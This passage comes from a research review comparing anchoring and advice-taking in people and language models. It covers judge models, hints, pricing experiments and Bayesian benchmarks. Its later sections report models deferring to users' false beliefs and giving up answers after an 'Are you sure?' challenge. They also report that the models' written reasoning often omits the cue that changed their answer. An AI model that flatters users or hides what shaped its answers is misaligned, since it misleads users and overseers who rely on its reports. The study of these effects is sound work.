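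The figures for the two weakest models are too imprecise to compare with other results. Jhang took one answer per question and condition for the main analysis, and the anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25. If a model's answers to one question happen to differ tenfold, that question's index is about 2.8 or −2.8. Weaker models' answers often change when a call is repeated. When Jhang repeated 40 single-estimate calls from the anchoring experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer 37 times, Qwen3-8B 23 times and gpt-oss-120b only 14 times. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 therefore does not show that it copies random numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval includes both medians Bose found, 0.000 and 0.951.

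Anchoring in advanced models may also be weakest on factual questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a wide range of experiments designed for people on several families of models. Advanced large models often answered rationally on tasks about beliefs, but on tasks about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. Jhang dropped questions that had no true answer, including ones about subjective preferences, bargaining and compensation, so a low index on the remaining questions may not carry over to prices or other matters of judgement.

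### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Famous experiments are a problem because models were probably trained on descriptions of them. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) describes an early test in which GPT-3 answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, with anchors 20 or 50 per cent above and below the true answers. A model might have learned the true answers, which would lower its anchoring index. It might also have learned how the participants behaved and be imitating them, which would bring its index closer to theirs.

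Bose found signs of the second danger in a conformity test based on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of participants go along with them. Llama 3.3 70B was given an agreeable personality and told which experiment it was in. It followed the majority in 46 per cent of trials with lines but in only 4 per cent of trials with invented strings of symbols, so most of the apparent replication depended on the familiar material.

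Naming an experiment in the prompt can be enough to produce an effect. Given no personality, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority on the line task when the prompt described it as routine, but did so in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt mentioned Asch. In some of those trials it stated the right answer before giving the wrong one. Naming the experiment had little effect on anchoring, with the median index staying at zero for known facts and rising from 0.95 to 1.01 for invented items. Imitation of a named experiment therefore does not explain Bose's anchoring results, although Bose tested this only on gpt-oss-120B.

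A hundred answers from one model are also a poor substitute for answers from a hundred people, and how much they vary depends on the model's settings. The index can still be compared with human figures because it uses medians. Cohen's d is misleading here, because a tiny shift can produce a very large d when a model gives almost the same answer every time. Replacing a population with one model can even reverse a result. In an experiment where people usually overestimate how many others share their preferences, Bose compared gpt-oss-120B's estimates with its own repeated answers, which were much more uniform than a human group's would be. As a result, the model appeared to underestimate agreement.

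The population also matters for the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman based theirs on the spread of people's estimates, so their two anchors for the length of the Mississippi differ by a factor of almost 29. Jhang's differ by a factor of 2.25 on every question. A person or a model could find both of Jhang's anchors plausible and still dismiss the low Mississippi anchor, 70 miles, as absurd.

Wording may cause more uncertainty than anything else. Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), which Bose summarises, measured eleven biases in eight models and separated the uncertainty due to chance variation between answers from that due to differences between versions of the prompt. Wording contributed more for most of the biases. Many effects were significant when Pagliaro analysed individual answers but failed a stricter test that compared versions of the prompt. Anchoring on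 factual quantities was weak. If three wordings gave indices of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a million more answers to the first would make the 0.1 more precise but give no information about the other two. Vaccaro's results show how wide the range can be. Human studies have the same problem, but psychologists have had fifty years to vary the wording.

Some large surveys of models do not use the anchoring index. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares estimates with and without an anchor on an eleven-point percentage scale. A scale this coarse can hide a small shift or enlarge it to a full step. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice scenarios and counted how often they chose an answer that fitted the bias. In one illustration, the researchers mention 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and ask how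 many people live in the state. They count an answer in the hundreds of thousands as biased.

By this measure, Microsoft's phi-4 gave biased answers in 32 per cent of the anchoring cases and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini in 46 per cent. These percentages measure how often answers were biased, not how far any estimate moved, so they are not equivalent to anchoring indices of 0.32 and 0.46. They also depend on the prompt. Adding detail to the prompt reduced most of the eight biases that Knipper and colleagues studied, by up to 14.9 per cent, but made one worse.

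### Judge models that see an earlier score

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. If the text fails, a model revises it and the judge grades it again, sometimes with the earlier score still in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score influences the next one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality.

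In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, the prompt also called the text a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. The models made 192,000 grading attempts, and 185,271 produced a valid score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

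| Judge model | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

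Scores fell in all eight models, and only Llama-3.1-8B's fall could easily be due to the choice of texts. The average fall was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points, and between 0.28 and 0.34 points for the other kinds of text. The table also shows that d is a poor basis for comparison, because it depends on how much a model's scores vary as well as how far they fall. Llama-3.2-3B has the largest d because its scores vary less, even though they fell by about a third as much as those of Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Comparing its d of 0.71 with the human average of about 0.8 would therefore be meaningless.

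Some of this may not be anchoring in the usual sense. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1 more closely on individual texts, with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On one summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.27. On one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw an earlier score, but the first digit was almost always 4, whatever the earlier score was. On both texts, GPT-4.1 moved about a quarter of the way from its score without an anchor to the average earlier score. An index that compares high with low anchors would miss most of the movement on the creative text.

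The model may have treated any failing score as a sign that somebody had found fault with the text. Calling the creative text a revision, without giving a score, lowered its grade by 0.20 points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of the implied criticism, because the third condition also added the attempt number, and no condition included an irrelevant number in the same place. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment also does not show whether a high score would raise the grade.

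The closest human comparison is Bornmann and Ganser's survey, in which random access codes influenced scientists' ratings of papers, with an anchoring index of about 0.07 to 0.10. GPT-4.1's index of 0.27 is higher, but it comes from a single text, and the prompt presented the earlier score as a genuine evaluation. Unlike a random code, such a score appears informative, so giving it some weight could be reasonable. A fair comparison would need human graders who saw the same earlier scores with the same description.

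The cue also lowered accuracy on real data with known answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. A person had classified each message, and an older model had classified 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6 per cent of those 222 correctly when it did not see the older model's label, and 11.3 per cent when it did. The researchers then supplied a wrong label for 219 other messages, which the older model had classified correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

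## Do the same conditions strengthen and weaken the effect?

Confidence weakens anchoring in both people and language models, and a believable source strengthens it in people and in several models. A perfectly rational judge would follow the same pattern, so these similarities don't show that people and models share a bias. Testing for a shared bias requires a standard for how far the information justifies moving an estimate, so that we can check whether people and models move theirs further.

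### How far an estimate should move

Suppose a judge has a rough idea of a quantity (the prior estimate) and then hears a figure from a source. The precision of each is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so a source that is typically off by 10 units has a precision of 0.01. If both uncertainties follow bell curves and the errors are unrelated, the best new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

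new estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + source precision × anchor) ÷ (prior precision + source precision)

If the same source gives a high anchor in one case and a low anchor in another, the prior estimate contributes equally to both results and cancels out of the gap between them. Dividing that gap by the gap between the anchors leaves:

anchoring index = source precision ÷ (prior precision + source precision)

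The correct index is therefore the source's share of the total precision. For a source with a standard deviation of 10 units, it depends on the judge's knowledge as follows:

| Quantity | Standard deviation of prior estimate | Prior precision | Correct index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 1 | 1 | 0.01 ÷ 1.01 = 0.01 |
| Half-known fact | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.50 |
| Invented item | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 ÷ 0.0101 = 0.99 |

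A number stated to be random has a precision of zero, so the correct index is 0 in every row, including the last. Even someone who knows nothing about an invented commodity can't learn about it from a number produced by a slot machine.

By this standard, the Berkeley median of 0.49 would be reasonable if the students thought the anchors were about as reliable as their own guesses. The index of 0.36 for the wheel of fortune reflects an error, because participants gave the wheel more than half as much weight as their own knowledge (0.36 ÷ 0.64 = 0.56). Bose's medians of 0 on known facts and about 1 on invented items are close to the first and last rows of the table. Both would be correct for an informative anchor, but the median of about 1 would be a serious error if the prompt had described the anchor as random.

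The formula uses the judge's own confidence, which may be misplaced, so a judge who is sure of a wrong answer should move as little as one who is sure of the right answer. The formula also gives the same index at any anchor distance, whereas people usually move a smaller share of the distance to an extreme anchor. That can be reasonable too, since a very surprising figure is a reason to doubt its source.

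### Confidence and accuracy

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) is the most direct test of how confidence affects anchoring in models. Owusu and Feldman put an irrelevant sentence before each of 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. For example, they stated that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. They tested three versions each of a Llama model and a Qwen model: a base version, one trained to follow instructions, and a "distilled" one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

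For each question, Owusu and Feldman chose nine candidate answers and calculated the probability the model assigned to each, instead of having the model write out an answer. They defined certainty as the highest of these probabilities when there was no anchor. They measured the anchor's effect with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. If the probability of 78 falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and that of 79 rises by 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

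More certain answers moved less. For each increase of one standard deviation in certainty, the distance fell by about 0.04, or 0.05 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Once Owusu and Feldman took certainty into account, accuracy made no detectable difference. A model that was sure Gandhi died at 72 would resist the slot machine about as well as one that was sure of the correct answer, 78. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* therefore treats anchoring as a lack of robustness rather than simply a lack of factual knowledge. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

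The precision formula predicts this pattern when the number comes from an informative source. A slot machine's number is uninformative, so it should not move the answers at all, however certain the model is. The six models thus adjust to their own uncertainty in roughly the right way, but they wrongly give weight to the slot machine's number.

Arithmetic may explain part of the link. Suppose the slot-machine sentence doubles the odds of the anchor as an answer. If the model initially has no preference among the nine candidates, the anchor's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.20. If the model initially gives another answer a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest equally, the anchor's probability rises from about 0.013 to 0.025. The odds double in both cases, but the increase in probability is about seven times smaller in the second. The result is therefore not evidence that a model assesses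 its own confidence before deciding whether to use the number.

People who think they know more about a subject also anchor less. Accuracy seems to make no difference to anchoring in these models, but it is less clear whether the same is true of people. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann gave people information about a subject, which probably made them both more accurate and more confident, so their results cannot show which of the two reduces anchoring.

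Owusu and Feldman also conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. The link was close to zero when they pooled the two base models and clearly stronger in the post-trained versions. The results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows how much the distance changes when certainty rises by one standard deviation.

| Version | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
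| Base | −0.055 | −0.023 |
| Trained to follow instructions | −0.053 | −0.084 |
| Distilled | −0.066 | −0.017 |

In Llama, the link between certainty and resistance is almost as strong before post-training as after it. In Qwen, the link is much stronger in the instruction-following version than in the base version, but it is weakest in the distilled version, which developers built from a different, mathematical base model. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the link looks weak when the base models are pooled because the two models' certainty scores are not on comparable scales. Post-training may therefore make certainty more comparable between models without strengthening the link within each model.

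### High and low anchors

High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 and was statistically significant in four models. It was largest when the models were moderately certain.

The total variation distance counts movement in any direction, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the estimates had moved towards the anchor. In the base models, the estimates did so at least 92 per cent of the time for both high and low anchors. In the instruction-following models, they did so 78 to 86 per cent of the time for high anchors but only 50 to 64 per cent for low ones, where chance would give about 50. So some of the movement after low anchors was not anchoring, and the difference between high and low anchors in these models is probably larger than the distances indicate.

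Jacowitz and Kahneman also found a larger effect for high anchors in people, but that may be because their participants' estimates could not fall below zero. This explanation does not directly apply to a measure that ignores how far apart the answers are.

The difference could still come from the models' original answers. If a model already gives the low anchor's value a probability of 0.5, showing it that anchor can raise the probability by at most 0.5, while showing it the high anchor can raise the probability of the high value by almost 1. Owusu and Feldman controlled for certainty and accuracy, but not for whether the original answer was closer to the low or the high anchor. A test with anchors equally far from each model's own estimate would remove this imbalance in distance.

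### Where the number comes from

A number from a supposedly reliable source anchors some models much more strongly than the same number presented as random. Jhang subtracted the anchoring index for the random number from the index for the reliable source. The difference was 0.46 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.18 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning effort, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The intervals for the other three configurations included zero, and those for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B were too wide to be informative.

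GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 for the reliable source means that the source received about three quarters as much weight as the model's own knowledge (0.43 ÷ 0.57 = 0.75). Jhang's anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low, so a model that started from the right answer and moved 43 per cent of the way towards the high anchor on a logarithmic scale would end up 19 per cent too high. However, the model could not have detected that the source was wrong, and giving the same weight to a real reference work might improve its answers.

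Jhang found a similar contrast in another experiment, which used non-numerical cues. Models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions and estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person involved. In some versions, one option was already in place or preselected, and the prompt said that this was random. Moving this label to the other option changed the average estimate by less than two percentage points in all six configurations, though the results for the two weakest models were again imprecise. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option, the change was more than five points in every configuration. People often favour existing arrangements and preselected options, but Jhang did not give human participants the same decisions.

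People also tend to give less weight to less informative anchors, but they don't reliably ignore random ones. Their index was 0.36 for the wheel of fortune and 0.07 to 0.10 for the access codes in Bornmann and Ganser's survey, and some other experiments found no effect. The indices for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were between −0.03 and 0.04. Knowing the answers can't fully explain the low indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because their estimates still moved towards the anchor from the supposedly reliable source. So these two models probably discount stated random numbers more than people do, at least on factual questions.

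This is not true of all models. The slot-machine sentence affected Owusu and Feldman's small models, and Huang and colleagues also found effects from such sentences. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they enter the prompt. Jhang considers it the earlier work most relevant to comparing sources.

A particularly clear test would be to give the model a number described as random, then ask it about an invented item. The correct index is 0, and the model has no stored answer that could keep the index there. A score close to 0 would therefore mean that the model was discounting the number because of its source, and a score close to 1 that it was copying the only number available.

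### Reasoning and capability

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning reduced the effect of a high opening price. The researchers had one model sell a product to another, using 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining, and gave each side a target price. They ran 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the first, they gave the seller no special instruction. In the second, they told the seller to open above its target, and in the third, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

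They report the result as the buyer's loss of "utility", a measure of how good the agreed price is for the buyer. Multiplying this loss by 0.7 gives the rise in the agreed price as a share of the gap between the two target prices.

| Buyer | Price rise, buyer not told | Price rise, buyer told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 18% | 0% |

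QwQ was significantly less affected than Qwen2.5 whether or not the buyer was told about the tactic. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o only when the buyer was told. In one apartment negotiation, the seller's target was $2,550, the buyer's was $1,530, and the seller opened at $2,850. When told about the tactic, GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400 and o1 $1,950.

QwQ and Qwen2.5 make the better comparison, because developers built QwQ from Qwen2.5. But the extra training may have improved QwQ's bargaining in other ways, and QwQ got better prices than Qwen2.5 even when the seller had no instruction to open high. The price rise also isn't a pure measure of anchoring, because the buyer can learn something about what the seller wants from the opening offer, and the instruction to open high may have made the seller more stubborn throughout the negotiation.

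Jhang's newer test of Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort suggests that reasoning can reduce deference to good and bad sources alike. The index for random numbers was already about 0.04 at low effort, so more reasoning could barely reduce it. For the supposedly reliable source, the index was 0.22 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. Ignoring the source was right here because its figures were wrong, but doing so would reduce accuracy when the source was right and the model's own memory was wrong. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and Jhang ran the settings on different schedules, so the difference needs to be replicated.

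By contrast, paying people for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring. Reasoning models may benefit because writing out intermediate steps helps them retrieve facts or do calculations, which gives them a firmer answer of their own. If so, their advantage should be smaller on invented items.

More capable models are not always less susceptible to anchoring. Larger models tended to have lower anchoring indices in Huang and colleagues' tests, but *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found consistent anchoring in Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B and less consistent results in even smaller models. According to Jhang's summary, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models of the time. Claude-4.5-Sonnet, one of the more capable judge models that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, lowered its scores the most after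 seeing an earlier score.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. On factual questions, a more capable model knows more answers, so its index should fall even if it is no better at recognising a useless number. A grading task has no answer to recall. Llama-3.1-8B had an index of 0.39 on Huang and colleagues' two-step questions, but its scores hardly changed in the grading experiment, so a model's susceptibility on one task does not reliably predict its susceptibility on another.

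*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing problem, with 20 runs per model in each of two anchor conditions. The index was about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer in every run, whatever the anchor. Twenty identical answers provide little more information than one, so the results show that these three models ignored the anchor in this problem, but not that they would ignore it in others.

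### Personality

The buyer's personality made no clear difference to anchoring in Takenami and colleagues' negotiation experiments. They set each buyer's "Big Five" traits by adding adjectives to the prompt, using "very" or "a bit" to vary the strength. Across six models, the correlations between these traits and the effect of the high opening price were all between −0.10 and 0.10, and none was statistically significant. The agreeable and sceptical personalities that Bose tested also had little effect on anchoring.

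The human correlations are also about zero on average, although Takenami and colleagues cite two studies that found links with particular traits. The null results in people and in models have different weaknesses. Tests of individual anchoring in people are so unreliable that they could miss a real link. In models, a few adjectives may change the tone of an answer without changing how the model arrives at a number.

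The table compares the conditions for which there is evidence on both sides.

| Condition | People | Language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confidence in one's own answer | Weaker | Weaker in six small models | Well, in direction |
| High rather than low anchor | Stronger in raw units | More probability moves | In direction, but causes may differ |
| Number described as random | From a clear effect to none | Almost no effect in the strongest models, some effect in small ones | Partly; the strongest models seem to discount it more |
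| Unrelated number mentioned in passing | Close to zero | Some effect in small models | Poorly for small models |
| More effort or reasoning | Little change | Weaker in some tests | Poorly, on limited evidence |
| Personality | About zero on average | No clear effect | Same result, but weak evidence on both sides |

### Conditions that models do not share

A researcher can pay a person for an accurate estimate, but can only tell a language model that a reward is available. Vaccaro compared system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) that described an incentive, gave the model a human-like persona, or did neither. If the incentive prompt changed the index, that would show that the model responds to text about rewards. But the model might be imitating how people behave when money is at stake, so the result would not show whether it had been careless before.

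Time pressure is also hard to reproduce. Telling a model to hurry only adds words to its prompt. Lowering its reasoning effort is a closer substitute, because it usually shortens the intermediate steps. But a person in a hurry may misread the question or miss a number, whereas a model on a low setting still processes the whole prompt.

The same difference affects comparisons of how people and models respond to numbers mentioned in passing. People seem to ignore many of these numbers, whereas a model's calculations include every number in its context, even one in an unrelated sentence. Researchers can also read small changes in a model's answer probabilities directly, as Owusu and Feldman did. A similarly small shift in people's estimates would be hard to detect without a very large sample, so some of the apparent difference between people and small models may come from the more sensitive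 measurement of models.

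## Do models take opinions and suggested answers the way people take advice?

People given advice on a numerical question usually move about two fifths of the way towards it, which is less than would be best for accuracy. Language models are much less consistent. Some barely react to advice, while others replace their own answer with the suggested one, and the same model can do either depending on when it gets the advice.

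### How people weigh advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. The true average may be lower, because the results showed signs of publication bias and because researchers typically count a move away from the advice as 0.

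The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, because the average of the two estimates is the best answer if judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. By the precision standard from the previous section, a weight of 0.39 would be correct only if the judge's own estimate were about 1.6 times as precise as the adviser's (0.61 ÷ 0.39), which can't be true in general when the advisers are people much like the judges. Psychologists call this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible causes: judges know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, and their first estimate acts as an anchor.

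What judges hear about an adviser changes the weight they give the advice only a little. Bailey and colleagues found that advice got a weight of 0.48 when the description suggested it was good, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested the advice was poor. An apparently poor adviser still got two thirds as much weight as an apparently good one. With a neutral description, the weight was 0.35 for questions with a correct answer and 0.55 for matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

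Useless advice also influences people. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, gave judges numbers that were supposedly random output from a computer and told them the numbers had no validity. The judges still could not ignore the numbers completely. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. The anchors had less influence than the advice, but they consistently affected the final answers.

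So people give too little weight to good advice (discounting) and too much to useless advice (anchoring). Both errors can occur in a judge whose use of advice varies too little with its quality.

### When a model can see its own first answer

If a judge's first answer works as an anchor, removing it should make advice more effective. Researchers can test this on a model by deleting its first answer from the context, whereas people can't forget an answer on request.

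Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, responds to advice. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed this choice or replaced it with "xx". It also described a fictitious adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, which the researchers could make agree, disagree or give no answer. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

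| Result | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85% | 39% |
| Final confidence in first answer, compared with the ideal: no advice | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| The same, after agreeing advice | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| The same, after opposing advice | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The ideal confidence comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees:

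odds on the first answer = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.7

Confidence should then fall by 0.17, to 0.63. When its answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 0.37 and reverse its choice. When the advice agreed with its answer, the change was only about 1.1 times the ideal amount.

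Gemma also followed opposing advice when the adviser was right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. Some of this switching would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from one call to the next. Allowing for that, the result resembles Schultze's finding that people cannot fully ignore random numbers.

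Human judges remember their first answers, so the fairer comparison with their discounting of advice is the condition that showed Gemma its own first answer. In that condition, Gemma's confidence in its first answer stayed slightly too high after opposing advice, as people's does. This small error was the result of two larger ones that nearly cancelled out. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21, but Gemma still overreacted to the advice by a factor of about 2. People's discounting could also combine two opposing errors, but researchers can't test this by hiding people's first answers from them, because people remember them.

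Gemma's first answer did not behave like an ordinary anchor, which should work whoever wrote it. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from another language model, showing it made little difference. Gemma changed its answer in 33 per cent of cases when the first answer was visible and 31 per cent when it was hidden. They conclude that the model favours consistency with its own earlier choices.

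GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but o1-preview did not provide the probabilities needed to check whether it did too. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

### Suggested answers to multiple-choice questions

Another kind of experiment adds a hint or a user's opinion to a multiple-choice question and compares the answers with and without it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models often changed factual answers to match what a user wanted. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) also examined whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint that had changed its answer.

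Later researchers have varied the source of a suggested answer while keeping the answer the same. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint to suggest the same wrong option. One hint attributes the option to a Stanford professor, another to an automated grading system, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. They added a sentence saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was right. They collected 200 to 500 answers to each version of each question, enough to estimate how the probability of every option changed.

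On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about the same factor whatever probability the model initially gave it, except near 0 and 1. If the factor were 2.7, for example, a probability of 10 per cent would become 23 per cent, and one of 50 per cent would become 73 per cent. The professor had the largest effect, while the friend and the dog had nearly identical effects. People similarly give good advisers more weight but give poor and neutral ones about the same weight. When the dog had a large effect on a question, the friend and the professor usually did too.

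A constant factor is also what Bayes' rule requires. With four options and an adviser who is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, it is:

factor = 3r ÷ (1 − r)

A factor of 2.7 would therefore be correct for an adviser who is right about 47 per cent of the time. For one who is right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, the factor should be 1, and for a less accurate adviser it should be below 1. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma raised the odds substantially even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25 per cent or zero. So the models' answers change in the right mathematical form, but by the wrong amount for the source's reliability. Warnings not to trust the source weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

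Wrong suggestions change the answers of larger models in a minority of cases, though the rates come from different tasks. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao with questions in which the user stated a false belief. DeepSeek without reasoning switched most often from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, at a rate of 12.1 per cent. Reasoning lowered the rate for DeepSeek and Doubao but raised it for Qwen. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), signs of prestige changed GPT-5.4's recommendations in 22.4 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 24.8 per cent.

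Models may also distinguish between human and artificial advisers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence language models more than other models do. In Hütter and Fiedler's experiments, it made no difference to people whether advice came from a human or a computer.

### Do models and people acknowledge the influence?

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether a cue changed its answer. In the paper-recommendation tests, GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in 8.3 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5 per cent, although prestige changed their recommendations about equally often. Even when a model mentions prestige, that does not show that prestige affected its recommendation.

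Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer to those preferences. All the models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message.

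Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers matched the user's preference, depending on how the information was provided. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a model deferred to the user.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that models nearly always gave in to the user in both their reasoning and their answer, or in neither. After a single message, the rates for reasoning and answers differed by 1.39 percentage points on average. But a model can argue for the user's wrong answer in its reasoning without mentioning that the user's opinion was the reason for it.

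Wilson and colleagues' prize experiment showed that people aren't good at reporting the influence either. In Hütter and Fiedler's experiments, people's confidence was related to how much they used a number presented as advice, but not to how much they used an arbitrary anchor. Hütter and Fiedler take this as a sign that people did not consider the anchors informative, even though their answers moved towards them. People usually report the influence afterwards, from memory, whereas a reasoning model writes its steps before it answers.

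### Suggested prices and "Are you sure?"

Pricing experiments are closer to the human experiments because the answer is a number, which can move part of the way toward a suggestion. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. Without a suggestion, the models' median answers were $65 and $58, respectively. In other prompts, the researchers added that an intern, a manager, the consultancy McKinsey or another source had suggested a particular price.

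Their average results give these anchoring indices:

| Low and high suggestions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160, both unreasonable for this product | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The models gave moderate suggestions a weight close to or above the 0.55 that people give to neutral advice on uncertain or subjective questions. Both models gave less weight to prices that the product's costs and market could not justify. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average answer by less than a dollar and GPT's by about $6.

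Credibility mattered more for Claude than it usually does for people. When the suggested price was $52, Claude moved 68 per cent of the way towards it if the suggestion came from McKinsey, but only 23 per cent if it came from an intern. GPT was less consistent. It treated these two sources very differently when the suggestion was $47, but at $70 its answer rose by about $11 whoever made the suggestion.

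The largest effect came from challenging an answer the model had already given. The follow-up message began with "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then gave the suggested price and its source. The table shows how often the models adopted exactly that price.

| Suggested price, compared with the usual one | Claude, suggestion in first prompt | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, suggestion in first prompt | GPT, after one challenge |
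|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 23% | 99.6% | 5% | 26% |
| 20% higher | 15% | 97.5% | 7% | 32% |
| 55% lower | 3% | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% higher | 0.1% | 63.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 0% | 0% |

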